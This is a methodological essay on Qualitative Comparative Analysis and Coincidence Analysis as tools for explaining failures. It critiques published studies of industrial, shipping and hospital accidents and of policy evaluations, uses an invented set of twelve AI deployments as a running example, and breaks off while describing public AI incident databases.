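A method passed a test if at least one of its models was correct or if it returned no model. On poor data with several values per condition, CNA did better than QCA mainly because it often returned nothing. On poor crisp-set data, CNA more often returned several models, and a researcher would not have known which was right. QCA usually returned a single model, which tended to be wrong when the data had several serious problems. In some tests with missing causes but no contrary cases, QCA gave precise answers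 more often than CNA and was about as reliable.

The comparison doesn't apply to every version of QCA. Baumgartner and Ambühl note that they did not test CCubes, a newer QCA algorithm that also builds up from single conditions. Their artificial data had roughly equal numbers of cases in each configuration, which is unlikely in real incident data.

### When failures are very common or very rare

Samples of AI incidents are likely to contain many failures and few comparison cases. De Souter (2024) shows why this makes consistency misleading in *Evaluating Boolean relationships in Configurational Comparative Methods*. Suppose 200 of a company's 211 employees are motivated, including 100 of the 110 who have a certain combination of conditions. The combination's consistency is high, at 0.91, but still lower than the 0.95 or so expected for a randomly chosen group of employees.

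The problem is that consistency ignores cases with neither the combination nor the outcome. De Souter therefore adds two *contrapositive* measures:

contrapositive consistency = cases with neither ÷ all cases without the outcome

contrapositive coverage = cases with neither ÷ all cases without the combination

They rely on the fact that "if the combination is present, the outcome occurs" means the same as "if the outcome does not occur, the combination is absent", so evidence for the second statement is also evidence for the first. Only one of the company's 11 unmotivated employees lacks the combination, so the combination's contrapositive consistency is 1/11, or 0.09. Adding 99 unmotivated employees without the combination would leave the ordinary consistency at 0.91 but raise the contrapositive consistency to 100/110, also 0.91.

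For the deployments, "A or (N and M)" has a contrapositive consistency of 6/7, or 0.86. If the analyst had collected only the six deployments in rows 110 and 011, the ordinary consistency and coverage would still be 0.83 and 1.0. But the contrapositive consistency would be zero, because the only deployment in that sample that did not fail has the combination.

De Souter tested the measures with CNA on noisy data from 50,000 random structures, in which 60 to 90 per cent of cases had the outcome. Models that met the contrapositive thresholds were correct much more often than the others, and nearly always correct when the share of cases with the outcome was at least as high as the consistency threshold. But few models met the contrapositive thresholds, and many correct models did not, so De Souter advises against discarding a model only because it fails to meet them. When nearly every case has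 the outcome, contrapositive consistency depends on the few cases that don't, so one coding error can change it a lot.

In *Data Imbalances in Coincidence Analysis*, Swiatczak and Baumgartner found that even extreme imbalance alone did not harm CNA. It caused serious problems when the data also had missing configurations or noise, as incident data usually do.

In a 2025 preprint, De Souter and Baumgartner, in *New sufficiency and necessity measures for model building with Coincidence Analysis*, proposed replacing the standard measures altogether. Their adjusted consistency gives more weight to counterexamples when the outcome is common and less when it is rare:

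adjusted consistency = F ÷ (F + w × S)

F is the number of cases with both the combination and the outcome, S is the number with the combination but not the outcome, and w is the total number of cases with the outcome divided by the total number without it. If the combination is unrelated to the outcome, the result is 0.5 no matter how common the outcome is.

The comparison used 9,000 data sets from 1,000 random structures, with the outcome in 10 to 90 per cent of cases. When only 10 per cent had the outcome, CNA with the standard measures returned nothing for 71 per cent of the data sets, and only 54 per cent of the remaining results contained a correct model. With adjusted consistency and a similarly adjusted version of contrapositive coverage, at least 89 per cent of the results contained a correct model at every outcome frequency. A combined score for correctness, completeness and returning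 an answer rose from 0.46 to 0.57. The adjusted measures made little difference when about half of the cases had the outcome.

These results are good for CNA on unbalanced crisp-set data, but every data set had at least 32 cases, so the results may not apply to a study of 15 incidents. Analysts can already try the measures because version 4.0.0 of the CNA software, released in 2025, includes many new ones, according to the University of Bergen's *News archive for Coincidence Analysis*.

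Switching measures can also change the answer without any new evidence. In the deployment example, A has an adjusted consistency of 3 ÷ (3 + 5/7 × 1), or 0.81, so it passes the 0.8 threshold that it failed with ordinary consistency. The analyst should therefore choose the measure before seeing which one keeps the preferred route.

### Which cases to reopen

The analyst can also use the formula to choose which case files to reopen. *Functions for Set-Theoretic Multi-Method Research and Advanced QCA*, by Oana, Medzihorsky and colleagues, provides software for combining QCA with case studies in this way.

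Analysts can look for a mechanism in a typical case, which has both the combination and the outcome. In the deployment example, this could be either of the failures coded 011. The analyst would want a timeline showing when the unfamiliar request arrived, what the reviewer saw before approving it, and when the first sign of trouble was logged. If errors appeared in the logs for three days before anyone was harmed, and staff could have stopped the system in that time, this would support the claim that the lack of monitoring mattered. If the harm came from a single payment that went through in two seconds, monitoring could not have prevented it, even though the deployment is coded 011.

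The untested setting, condition N, needs the same scrutiny. A hospital might use a model on patients unlike those in its tests, but the failure might involve a patient whom the tests did cover. N would then be present without contributing to the failure. If this were true of both 011 failures, "N and M" would no longer be a plausible explanation, no matter how consistent the row is.

The deployment coded 110 that did not fail may have been lucky. If it never received the kind of request that caused the other failures, it provides little evidence that the combination is safe. A failure that no combination accounts for is also worth examining, because it may reveal a missing condition. At a threshold of 0.75, every failure is accounted for, but at 0.8 all three failures in row 110 would be unaccounted for.

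Pairs that differ in one condition allow a more direct test. The deployments coded 011 and 010 differ only in monitoring. If monitoring explains their different outcomes, the files on the 010 deployments should include records of someone noticing a problem and stepping in. If no problems arose, something else probably kept those systems safe. A file without such records doesn't prove that no problems arose, since operators may not record problems they catch early.

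Such evidence is most convincing if the investigator could have found the opposite. Investigators can make this more likely by writing down what each route predicts before they reopen the files, and by asking someone who doesn't know the formula to prepare the timelines.

### Problems that remain

Every test above can miss a cause that was not measured. Suppose an overworked team built both deployments coded 011, and the same pressure led it to skip monitoring and to introduce a serious bug. The pattern "N and M" would stay the same at any threshold, and shuffling the outcomes would not reveal the problem, because the pattern is real. But adding monitoring might not have prevented either failure. Baumgartner and Ambühl guarantee correct results from CNA only if every unmeasured cause that affects the outcome independently of the measured conditions is the same in all cases. Low coverage can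 be a sign that this assumption is false, but it can also be false when coverage is full. Case files might reveal that the team was overworked, if someone recorded it.

Biased selection is even harder to detect from within a sample. Suppose four more deployments coded 110 ran without trouble, so nobody reported on them. The row's true consistency would then be 3/8, or 0.38, instead of 0.75. Dropping cases and redrawing samples cannot correct this, because all the new samples come from the same twelve deployments. The analyst would have to find the missing deployments through a source that lists systems whether or not they failed, such as a customer list or a register of systems.

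Sources can also share an error. Three news articles and a database entry may all repeat one company's statement that a person approved every action. If the statement is false, two coders who rely on these sources would agree and both be wrong. An analyst can find such an error only with evidence from a different origin, such as the system's approval logs or testimony from the person who was supposed to check the actions.

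## What has QCA found about the causes of accidents?

Researchers have applied QCA to explosions, shipping accidents and medical errors. Such events are a promising subject for the method because official investigators have usually reconstructed them before a researcher starts coding them. Most of the recent studies use Chinese cases. *Generation paths of major production safety accidents* (Zhou, Zhang and Fu, 2023) analysed 37 industrial accidents, and *Causal factors and configuration paths for chemical occupational accidents* (Wang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) analysed 154 in the chemical industry. *Critical points of multiple defenses and system resilience reconstruction* (Li, 2026) studied 33 accidents on inland waterways. *A systemic approach to accident prevention* (Liu, Zhang and Feng, 2025) studied 16 accidents from each of five fields: chemicals, construction, transport, coal mining and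 fires. *Laadullinen vertaileva analyysi terveydenhuollon vaaratapahtumiin myötävaikuttavista tekijöistä* (Lehesvuo and Nordin, 2026) studied 20 patient safety events at one Finnish hospital.

| Study | Groups compared | Conditions | Rows with cases | Solution | Robustness tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 18 major accidents, 19 lesser ones | 5 | Not given (of 32) | Intermediate | None reported |
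| Wang and colleagues | 73 severe, 81 mild | 5 | Not given (of 32) | Intermediate | Higher consistency threshold; more cases per row |
| Li | 10 serious, 23 minor | 10 | At most 33 of 1,024 | Intermediate | None reported |
| Liu and colleagues | More and less severe, by field | 4 | Not given (of 16) | Intermediate | Three stricter thresholds |
| Lehesvuo and Nordin | 11 harmful events, 9 near misses | 5 | 14 of 32 | Conservative | None reported |

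The Chinese studies all used a consistency threshold of 0.8, although Li gives 0.9 in another passage. Wang and colleagues required two cases per row, and the other three studies required one. The two studies with robustness tests describe their results as stable but do not print the alternative solutions, so readers cannot tell which parts were robust.

### Severity and occurrence

None of the five studies includes a factory, voyage or treatment in which nothing went wrong. Zhou and colleagues explain that researchers cannot measure accidents that did not happen. Factories without accidents exist, but nobody writes investigation reports about them. Doing the same in the deployment example would mean ranking the five failures by damage and ignoring the seven deployments that worked.

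Comparing severe accidents with mild ones can explain why some accidents are worse than others, but not why accidents happen. Suppose poor maintenance triples the number of gas explosions but has no effect on how many people each one kills. Poor maintenance would be equally common in severe and mild explosions, so the comparison would miss the most useful thing to fix. Shift changes might stand out instead, because more people are in the building then, even if shift changes never cause an explosion.

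Looking only at accidents can also make the absence of a problem seem dangerous. Suppose that out of 1,000 voyages, 100 have a crew error and 100 have an engine failure, including 10 with both. Either problem causes an accident, but only engine failures sink ships. Of the 190 accidents, the 90 without a crew error all involve engine failure, so all 90 are sinkings. Only 10 of the 100 accidents with a crew error are sinkings. If the researcher had no data on engines, QCA would identify the absence of crew error as sufficient for a sinking. But across all 1,000 voyages, the ship sinks 10% of the time whether or not the crew makes an error.

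The studies also define severe accidents differently. Chinese regulations have a category for accidents with three to nine deaths, or comparable injuries or losses. Wang and colleagues count these accidents as severe, while Zhou and colleagues put them in the milder comparison group, where they make up 12 of the 19 cases. An explosion that killed five people would therefore count as severe in the first study but not in the second.

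Explaining severity can still help limit the harm once something has gone wrong. The Finnish study suits this aim best, because a near miss is an event that could have harmed a patient but did not.

### Six paths from seven shipping accidents

Li coded ten problems as present or absent: too small a crew, vessel failure, improper operation, leaving the designated route, overloading, improper draught, poor lookout, darkness or poor visibility, bad weather or water conditions, and faulty terminals or waterway facilities. The solution for serious accidents has six paths, with a consistency of 1.0 and a coverage of 0.7. The coverage figures for the separate paths show that these seven accidents had seven different combinations:

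| Path | Problems present in the accident |
|---|---|
| 1 | Small crew, improper operation, darkness |
| 1 and 2 | Small crew, improper operation, darkness, overloading |
| 2 | Small crew, improper operation, darkness, overloading, poor lookout |
| 3 | Vessel failure, overloading, darkness |
| 4 | Small crew, poor lookout, darkness |
| 5 | Small crew, vessel failure, improper operation, poor lookout |
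| 6 | Small crew, darkness, bad weather, faulty facilities |

Paths 3 to 6 specify all ten conditions, so each is just the complete list of codes for one accident. Path 1 leaves out overloading because two accidents that differed only in overloading were both serious. Path 2 leaves out the lookout for the same reason. The minimisation adds nothing else to what investigators had already recorded about each accident.

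Li calls this an intermediate solution, but the published paths look exactly like a conservative solution. They include conditions such as "no bad weather", which an analyst who expected each problem to make accidents worse would normally drop from a path to a serious accident.

Li names path 2 "Systemic Safety Failure Driven by Economic Motives", but none of the ten conditions measures motives or costs. Two accidents support the path. Overloading may well have been a way to save money, but showing this would require evidence from the case files, such as the owner's instructions to the crew.

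The perfect consistency is also unimpressive with so many conditions. If a researcher tossed a coin for every condition and outcome in 33 cases, the truth table would have about a 77 per cent chance of containing no contradictory rows. The real data did contain contradictory cases. Three serious accidents fit none of the paths, and since a single case was enough for a row, they must have had the same codes as at least one minor accident.

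A simple count is more informative. The crew was below the legal minimum in eight of the ten serious accidents and ten of the 23 minor ones, so 44 per cent of the accidents with too small a crew were serious, compared with 13 per cent of the others. If crew size were unrelated to severity, at least eight of the serious accidents would involve too small a crew about 6 per cent of the time. That figure is not corrected for testing ten conditions. The pattern can be found without QCA and is a reasonable lead for further study.

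### Harm and near misses in a hospital

Lehesvuo and Nordin coded five contributing factors: poor communication among staff, difficulty communicating with the patient, an active error such as a missed diagnosis or wrong dose, staff shortages or a heavy workload, and inadequate procedures. They found three routes to harm:

- an active error, without problems in staff communication or procedures (five events)
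- an active error and a staff shortage or heavy workload, without communication problems of either kind (three events)
- an active error and difficulty communicating with the patient, without staff communication problems or a staff shortage (two events)

Some events fit two of the three routes, so the routes together account for eight of the 11 harmful events. All three routes include the absence of communication problems among staff. Lehesvuo and Nordin suggest that recent efforts to improve staff communication may explain this surprising result, or that such problems went unrecorded.

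The paper's table of cases suggests another explanation. Three harmful events did involve poor communication among staff, but they had the same combinations of conditions as some near misses. Two of them shared one combination with one near miss, and the third shared another combination with two near misses. Neither combination contributed to the solution, so the solution left out every harmful event with a staff communication problem. The paper nevertheless reports a consistency of 1.0 for every combination.

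None of the nine near misses involved difficulty communicating with the patient, but neither did eight of the 11 harmful events. The absence of this difficulty was therefore necessary for a near miss in this sample, but far from sufficient. Lehesvuo and Nordin also infer that events without this difficulty did not lead to harm, which treats the necessary condition as a sufficient one.

The case descriptions give better evidence that patients can prevent harm. A nurse told one patient to expect two bags of blood that day, and the patient replied that they had already had two. The computer had no record of the second bag, but a colleague from the morning shift confirmed it. Another patient noticed that a label said to inject a drug three times a day, when the hospital had said once. The code for communication records only that nobody reported a difficulty, so it misses that both patients caught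 a mistake.

The finding about active errors is also less informative than it looks. All 11 harmful events involved an active error, compared with five of the nine near misses. But the study defines harmful events as preventable, and its examples of active errors include inadequate monitoring and delays in treatment, so almost any harmful event would involve at least one.

### One combination for opposite outcomes

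Wang and colleagues scored accidents on five kinds of deficiency: safety culture, safety management, workers' safety capability, unsafe behaviour and worksite hazards. Each deficiency had several subcategories, and its score was the share of them that applied to the accident. They found four paths to severe accidents, with a consistency of 0.915 and a coverage of 0.766, and three paths to mild accidents, with a consistency of 0.771 and a coverage of 0.838.

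The combination of poor safety culture, weak management, unsafe behaviour and a hazardous worksite appears in both solutions, leading to severe accidents with a consistency of 0.95 and to mild accidents with a consistency of 0.83. A developer of safety rules could not use it to tell which kind of accident to expect.

Fuzzy sets allow such results. An accident might have a membership of 0.3 in a combination, 0.6 in severity and therefore 0.4 in the absence of severity. Because 0.3 is lower than both 0.6 and 0.4, the case counts fully in favour of both claims. Many QCA researchers also report the *proportional reduction in inconsistency* (PRI), which removes this overlap and is low when a combination fits an outcome and its absence about equally well. Wang and colleagues do not report it.

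Their published figures suggest a more basic problem. For a necessary condition, consistency divided by coverage equals the sum of the condition's scores divided by the sum of the outcome scores. A condition and its negation add up to 1 in every case, so adding their two ratios gives 1 divided by the average outcome score. For safety culture, the results are:

severe accidents: 0.8456/0.8022 + 0.4447/0.9082 = 1.54, so the average is 0.65

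mild accidents: 0.8849/0.5754 + 0.6793/0.7060 = 2.50, so the average is 0.40

The other four conditions give the same two averages. The figures also imply an average score for poor safety culture of 0.68 in the first analysis and 0.62 in the second, which is impossible if both analyses used the same 154 accidents. An ordinary accident scores exactly 0.4 on severity. One analysis therefore seems to have contained only the severe accidents and the other only the mild ones.

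If so, neither analysis compared severe accidents with mild ones. Every accident in the severe group scores at least 0.6 on the outcome, so any combination of conditions in which no accident scores above 0.6 gets perfect consistency. Raising the consistency threshold from 0.8 to 0.85, as Wang and colleagues did in one robustness test, would not reveal this problem.

The same arithmetic gives the average of each condition in the two groups. Poor culture and weak management were slightly more common in severe accidents than in mild ones (0.68 against 0.62, and 0.59 against 0.51). Deficient worker capability and unsafe behaviour were less common in severe accidents (0.33 against 0.44, and 0.61 against 0.66). These modest differences give little support to the conclusion that poor safety culture is the core cause of severe accidents.

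Liu and colleagues required a minimum PRI of 0.5. Yet their table for fires, as printed, lists the same three kinds of failure as a route to both high economic losses (consistency 0.66) and lower losses (consistency 0.77).

### Necessary and sufficient

Both remaining Chinese studies confuse necessity with sufficiency at important points. Zhou and colleagues call a condition sufficient if between 80 and 90 per cent of major accidents had it. Weak safety management passes this test because 15 of the 18 major accidents had it. But 13 of the 19 lesser accidents had it too, so only 54 per cent of the accidents with weak safety management were major.

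The main solution has five paths, with a consistency of 1.0 and a coverage of 0.68. Some of the figures cannot be right. Path 2 is reported to cover 22 per cent of the outcome in total, but 37 per cent that no other path covers, and the second figure cannot be larger than the first. Production behaviour is scored only 0 or 1, so the shares of major accidents with and without irregular behaviour should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.4. Irregular behaviour is also coded as 1 in the rules but treated as 0 in the results. Anyone who wanted to act on the five paths would first need the original data.

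One condition may also be a result of the outcome. Zhou and colleagues measure a firm's ability to respond by the time between the accident and the end of the response, but a large explosion takes longer to deal with than a small one, even if the response is equally good.

Liu and colleagues combine QCA with *Necessary Condition Analysis*, which estimates the minimum level of a condition that a given level of the outcome requires. For chemical accidents, they find that deaths at the 40 per cent level require a level of at least 0.6 per cent for errors in feedback between organisations. They write that an increase of 0.6 per cent may trigger such a death toll, but this minimum is only necessary, so reaching it need not cause that many deaths.

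### What investigation reports contribute to the coding

Official reports make this kind of research possible. Investigators can visit the site, interview witnesses and demand documents, which few academic researchers can do. A common format also helps coders find the same information in each case. In Li's study of shipping accidents, the two coders initially agreed on 93 per cent of their codes. That is a good result, but it leaves about 23 disagreements over the 330 codes for conditions, and four of the study's six paths depend on one accident each.

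The reports also determine which causes a researcher can find. Wang and colleagues excluded accidents without a finding of liability, so every case they kept had someone officially to blame. They then built their conditions from the causes listed in the reports. The 16 categories include ignorance of the law, improper command and inadequate safety facilities, but not weather or commercial pressure.

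Sorting causes into categories can greatly change how they are described. For example, investigators of an explosion at a Shanghai petrochemical plant mentioned a 60 per cent cut in safety investment. Wang and colleagues coded this, together with a poor risk assessment, as "disregard for abnormal operating conditions and safety red lines", which counts towards poor safety culture. A reader of the final solution would look for a problem with attitudes and might never consider the budget.

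Researchers also add their own theories. Both Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues discuss the 2019 explosion at Tianjiayi Chemical, where waste had been stored illegally for years. Wang and colleagues code the illegal storage under safety culture. Liu and colleagues present the explosion as an example of poor feedback, using a model that treats safety as a problem of control, in which organisations give instructions and receive feedback. Each group then recommends improving what its own conditions measure.

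Coders can also disagree about basic facts. Zhou and colleagues cite the 2016 collapse of a cooling tower in Fengcheng as a typical accident without abnormal production behaviour. Liu and colleagues write that workers removed formwork, the moulds that hold wet concrete, before the concrete was strong enough. Zhou and colleagues may have classified the early removal as a technical violation instead, but that choice could move the accident to another row.

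Severe accidents usually get more thorough investigations than mild ones, which affects any comparison between them. Lehesvuo and Nordin had an investigation report or preliminary report for all 11 harmful events, but only the original notification for eight of the nine near misses. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from how thoroughly the events were documented.

The problem may be worse for Liu and colleagues, whose conditions appear to be counts of the errors in each report. In the chemical industry, ten errors in control activities put an accident at the crossover point, and about 55 make it a full member of the set. When a disaster kills many people, investigators examine more companies and government offices, each of which can add errors to the count. In fires, the number of control errors correlated with the number of deaths at 0.96. Poor control might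 kill more people, but longer reports on deadlier fires would produce the same correlation.

Choosing well-documented cases does not solve this. Liu and colleagues chose the most complete reports. In *Research on the Effective Reduction of Accidents on Operating Vehicles with fsQCA*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022) selected commercial vehicle accidents that had attracted wide public attention. Such accidents have better records, but a mild accident that becomes famous is probably unusual in other ways.

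Evidence from outside the reports can help. Zhou and colleagues checked technical requirements on a company information website. They measured government supervision by counting provincial safety policies from the three years before each accident. This count is crude, but it does not depend on how long investigators spent on the case.

### Combinations without a test on new accidents

None of the five studies tested its combinations on accidents that it had not used to find them. Wang and colleagues came closest. They set aside 15 of their 154 accidents to check whether their coding scheme needed any new categories, and it did not. They then included those 15 accidents in the main analysis, so the accidents could not be used to test the combinations.

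Such a test would take little work for some of these studies. Li's study covers accidents from 2017 to 2019, so a researcher could code later accidents with the same rules. Path 1 implies that an accident will be serious if it involves too small a crew, improper operation and darkness, with none of the other problems except perhaps overloading. One minor accident of this kind would show that the path is not perfectly consistent, and several would give good reason to abandon it. The researcher would need to code from reports with the casualties and damage removed, because knowing that a ship sank could influence their judgement of whether the crew operated it improperly.

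For now, these studies support using QCA to organise accident reports and choose which ones to compare more closely. They do not establish that any of the published combinations causes severe accidents, or accidents in general. The Finnish study is the easiest to learn from because it prints the codes for all 20 events. Readers can find its two mixed rows and ask the hospital what distinguished the harmful events from the near misses. Liu and colleagues also published a supplementary file on their 80 accidents, and Wang and colleagues offer their raw data on request.

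## How well has QCA served policy research?

Unlike accident researchers, policy researchers can often study cases where nothing went wrong, because an organisation that funds a programme usually knows everywhere it has run. Typically the programme worked in some places but not others, there are too few places for ordinary statistics, and the funder wants to know which circumstances determined whether it worked.

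*Qualitative Comparative Analysis as an Evaluation Tool* (Pattyn, Molenveld and Befani, 2018) describes one such evaluation. The Dutch charity Hivos ran two funds that supported investigative journalism in Kenya and Tanzania. After one newspaper report, Tanzania's inspector general of police reshuffled regional commanders. Hivos wanted to know why some reports got a response from powerful people and others did not. It chose QCA because it expected causes to combine. For example, a story on an important topic might get a response only if other media picked it up. Hivos also expected several routes to a response, and thought a lack of response might need its own explanation.

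The evaluators covered 43 of the 87 finished media products in Kenya and 217 of the 527 in Tanzania. They listed ten conditions, which can form 1,024 combinations, so an analysis that used all ten would have no cases for at least 79 per cent of the combinations, even in Tanzania. The evaluation ran from autumn 2013 to early 2015, much longer than the three to six months that TASO estimates.

Some policy studies have the accident studies' problem in reverse, because they include only successes. Compton, Luetjens and 't Hart, in *Designing for Policy Success*, analysed 33 policies and concluded that an inclusive policy process was pivotal. But all 33 came from research projects on successful policies, so the analysis cannot show whether failed policies had less inclusive processes.

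### Forest policy across countries

REDD+ is an international scheme that rewards developing countries for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. Korhonen-Kurki, Brockhaus and colleagues (2019), in *What drives policy change for REDD+?*, compared 13 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, some of which had made progress with the scheme while others had not. They first looked at institutional conditions and found two combinations that helped:

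- The country had already begun to change its policies.
- Forests were scarce and the country had no effective forestry policies.

Korhonen-Kurki and colleagues then added conditions about the people and organisations involved. They concluded that powerful coalitions for change, combined with strong ownership and leadership, could be a strong incentive for progress, as could results-based funding.

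A donor could use the second combination to decide where the scheme is likely to make progress, though no government would make its forests scarce or abolish its forestry policies to qualify for it. Donors can also choose to pay for results, but they may offer such payments mainly to countries that already look likely to succeed, in which case the payments would accompany progress without causing it.

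### Environmental assessments in Switzerland

Barbara Befani and Fritz Sager studied why Swiss authorities carried out some environmental impact assessments well and others badly. Their 2010 study, which Sean Tanner summarises in an article for the symposium *Set-Theoretic Comparative Methods* (Collier, 2014), compared 15 assessments on six conditions: a clear definition of the project, early discussion of all relevant questions, systematic management by the public agency, early involvement of stakeholders, high political sensitivity about the environment, and a large project. They found six combinations of these conditions for each outcome, listed separately in the two columns.

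| Assessment carried out well | Assessment carried out badly |
|---|---|
| Clear definition, early discussion | Unclear definition, large project |
| Early discussion, low sensitivity | Unclear definition, high sensitivity |
| Early discussion, small project | Unclear definition, no early discussion |
| Clear definition, high sensitivity, large project | No early discussion, no systematic management |
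| Clear definition, systematic management, large project | No early discussion, low sensitivity |
| Clear definition, systematic management, high sensitivity | No early discussion, small project |

The 12 combinations account for all 15 assessments. But six conditions make 64 possible combinations, and the two lists predict an outcome for each, so at least 49 of the predictions are for combinations that nobody observed.

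For 14 of the 64, the lists contradict each other. For example, if a large project has an unclear definition and early discussion, in a place with low sensitivity, the second entry on the left predicts a good assessment and the first entry on the right predicts a bad one. All 14 concern projects that have either a clear definition or early discussion, but not both. The lists consistently predict that projects with both do well and projects with neither do badly, so these predictions are the most credible part of the result.

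### Does a decision-maker need the size of an effect?

Tanner argues that QCA is unsuitable for evaluating policies because decision-makers need to know how much a policy changes an outcome and how certain the estimate is. Policies often have small effects that still matter. For example, he cites a study which found that people exercised 2.4 per cent more, on average, when the price of petrol rose by a dollar. The increase was 3.7 per cent for people on middle incomes and undetectable in the lowest socioeconomic group. Expensive petrol is neither necessary nor sufficient for exercise, so QCA would probably miss this effect.

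QCA also removes units that decision-makers understand. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a minimum wage of $10.10 would reduce employment by 500,000 and raise the earnings of low-wage workers by $31 billion. A fuzzy-set study could show only that a higher minimum wage, perhaps with other conditions, was enough for membership in the set of countries with high unemployment. The scores can be hard to interpret. Tanner criticises a study of employment policy in which South Korea scored 0.95 for high temporary employment and Japan only 0.58, although about 30 per cent of workers in both countries were temporary.

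Tanner's other main objection is that none of the five QCA studies he reviewed discussed why some places or people received a policy and others did not. Without a good answer to that question, a researcher cannot separate the policy's effect from the effects of whatever led to its adoption.

A larger sample did not solve these problems. One of the five studies covered 90 people who were out of work because of ill health and had taken part in a programme to improve it. Its five conditions allowed 32 possible combinations, and the study reported 30 of them as routes to better health. One route was being a younger, highly skilled man who rarely talked to his neighbours, and another was being an older, low-skilled man who rarely did so. Tanner doubts that anyone could base a policy on this.

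Rohlfing and Schneider (2014) reply in *Clarifying Misunderstandings, Moving Forward*. They accept that QCA is close to useless for measuring small separate effects, but they would be surprised if policy researchers never cared about the joint effects of several measures. They also object that Tanner compared some of the best quantitative studies with ordinary QCA studies, and they see no obstacle to combining QCA with random assignment. But they concede that QCA researchers had hardly ever considered how to rule out problems such as a common cause.

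Part of the disagreement is about which question to ask. Thomann and Maggetti (2017), in *Designing Research With Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)*, recommend the method for finding the causes of a given effect, whereas Tanner's evaluators want to know the effects of a given cause.

Still, one of Tanner's examples shows that other methods can also find effective packages. In an experiment to help teenage mothers finish school, mothers received financial incentives, help from a case manager, both or neither. Incentives alone had a marginal effect and case management alone had none, but the two together had a clear effect. The researchers found the package and could also measure how much it helped, so a government that can run such an experiment has little need for QCA.

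### Testing the argument on the Swiss results

An agency that wants to rewrite its procedures cannot rerun its 15 past assessments as an experiment. The Swiss results suggest that it should require a clear definition and early discussion for every project, regardless of size or sensitivity. An estimate of the average effect of early discussion would not show whether early discussion was enough by itself or also needed a clear definition. Rohlfing and Schneider are therefore right that some decisions depend on which combination of conditions is sufficient.

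But the agency would also need to know how much the package would help. The study counted an assessment as bad whether it missed a deadline or completely failed to comply with the rules. Preventing complete failures could justify hiring more staff, while preventing a few missed deadlines might not.

The evidence for the package is also thin. Each combination has only 1.25 assessments on average, and Tanner notes that some have just one. Suppose four of the 15 projects had both a clear definition and early discussion, and all four assessments went well. If half of all assessments go well anyway, this would happen by luck 1 time in 16.

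Developers' experience might also be a common cause. Experienced developers may define their projects clearly and also submit their documents on time. A rule that forces inexperienced developers to write clearer definitions might then have little effect on their assessments.

The results are good enough to justify a cheap change, such as holding the first meeting earlier. Tanner's criticism is correct for expensive changes, which the results do not justify. The agency could introduce a change in some offices first and count missed deadlines and serious violations separately, which would give it the effect size that the QCA study lacks.

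### How carefully do researchers use the method?

Rohlfing and Schneider distinguish between a method and its use, so it is important to know how researchers use QCA in practice. In *Approaches to Qualitative Comparative Analysis and good practices*, Thomann, Ege and Paustyan (2022) reviewed 123 analyses in 86 articles from public administration journals. They checked each analysis against up to 20 recommended practices, leaving out any that did not apply.

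On average, the analyses followed about 57 per cent of the recommendations. Just over a third followed at least two thirds of them. Most authors explained how they chose their cases and published the solution formula, but other problems were common:

- Only 30 per cent of truth-table rows had any cases, on average.
- Authors rarely reported all three solutions, so readers could not see how much the result depended on assumptions about empty rows.
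- Most authors justified their consistency thresholds by convention and not by anything specific to their data.
- Almost all presented their formulas as causal relationships.

QCA practice has improved over the years, mainly in the analysis. Thomann and colleagues found no clear improvement in the earlier steps, such as choosing and calibrating conditions. Better software may explain the difference, since it can compute a solution correctly, but researchers still have to decide what should count as adequate monitoring.

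They also found that many studies mixed incompatible approaches. For example, some authors tested for necessary conditions separately, as researchers who prefer the intermediate solution do, but then interpreted only the parsimonious solution. Studies with more mixing followed fewer of the recommendations. In the studies that most consistently did well, the authors tested expectations they had stated in advance and used knowledge of individual cases to interpret the results.

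The score shows whether a study was done carefully and openly, which makes it easier for readers to find weak points, but a high score does not mean that the study's conclusions are true. The highest-scoring study of this type followed 87 per cent of the applicable recommendations, but it had only 11 cases and half of its truth-table rows were empty. A low score doesn't prove that the conclusions are false either, and some of the recommendations are in dispute.

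### Using the results to prevent failures

In his introduction to the symposium, Collier distinguishes blocking causes, which prevent an outcome, from triggering causes, which ensure that it occurs. The absence of a necessary condition is a blocking cause, so one measure that removes the condition is enough to prevent the outcome.

People can break a sufficient combination by removing any one of its parts, which helps when they cannot change some of the conditions. For example, an agency can break the combination "unclear definition and large project" by insisting on a clear definition, even though it cannot make a large project small.

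However, breaking one combination prevents a failure only if no other combination applies. Tanner considers an agency that tries to avoid the combination "no early discussion and no systematic management" by improving its management. If the project is also unclearly defined, better management will not prevent a bad assessment, because "unclear definition and no early discussion" is enough for one. No single measure breaks all six combinations for bad assessments. A clear definition breaks three and early discussion breaks four, but together they break all six.

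The same reasoning applies to the twelve AI deployments, where the intermediate solution was "(A and N) or (N and M)" and the parsimonious one was "A or (N and M)". A developer who does not know which solution is right could require human approval together with either relevant tests or monitoring. Either package prevents every combination in all three solutions. Six of the twelve deployments already had at least one of these packages, and none of those six failed.

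The developer would have to pay for two measures instead of one, and QCA cannot show whether the extra protection is worth the cost. The answer depends on how often such failures happen, how much harm they do and how many of them the second measure would prevent.

A measure may also work less well when it is required than it did in the original cases, where operators chose it. Operators who chose to have a person approve each action may have given that person enough time and the authority to refuse. If a new rule requires other operators to add approval, some may assign one employee to approve hundreds of actions an hour. An analyst might give both kinds of deployment the same code for A, although only the first provides much protection.

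## What do records of AI incidents contain, and what is missing?

A researcher replacing the twelve invented deployments with real ones would probably start with a public collection of AI incidents. The main collections contain dozens of cases of many kinds of failure. But their editors set out to record harm, and a configurational study also needs information about conditions and about systems that caused no harm.

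### How incidents enter the collections

Anyone can submit a published report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which the Responsible AI Collaborative runs. Editors review each submission and group reports of the same event under one incident number. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents in March 2025, with between one and 58 reports each. By mid-November 2026, the incident numbers had reached 1828.

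The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC) began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Its editors also review public submissions. They accept both incidents and controversies involving any algorithm or automated process.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) automates the work, as it explains in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Another model fills in the data fields from three of the articles. At the start of December 2026, the monitor listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards, about 1,900 more than in mid-September.

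For its tracker, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to reclassify incidents from the AIID instead of collecting its own. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* describes a test of this process.

| Collection | Source of entries | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
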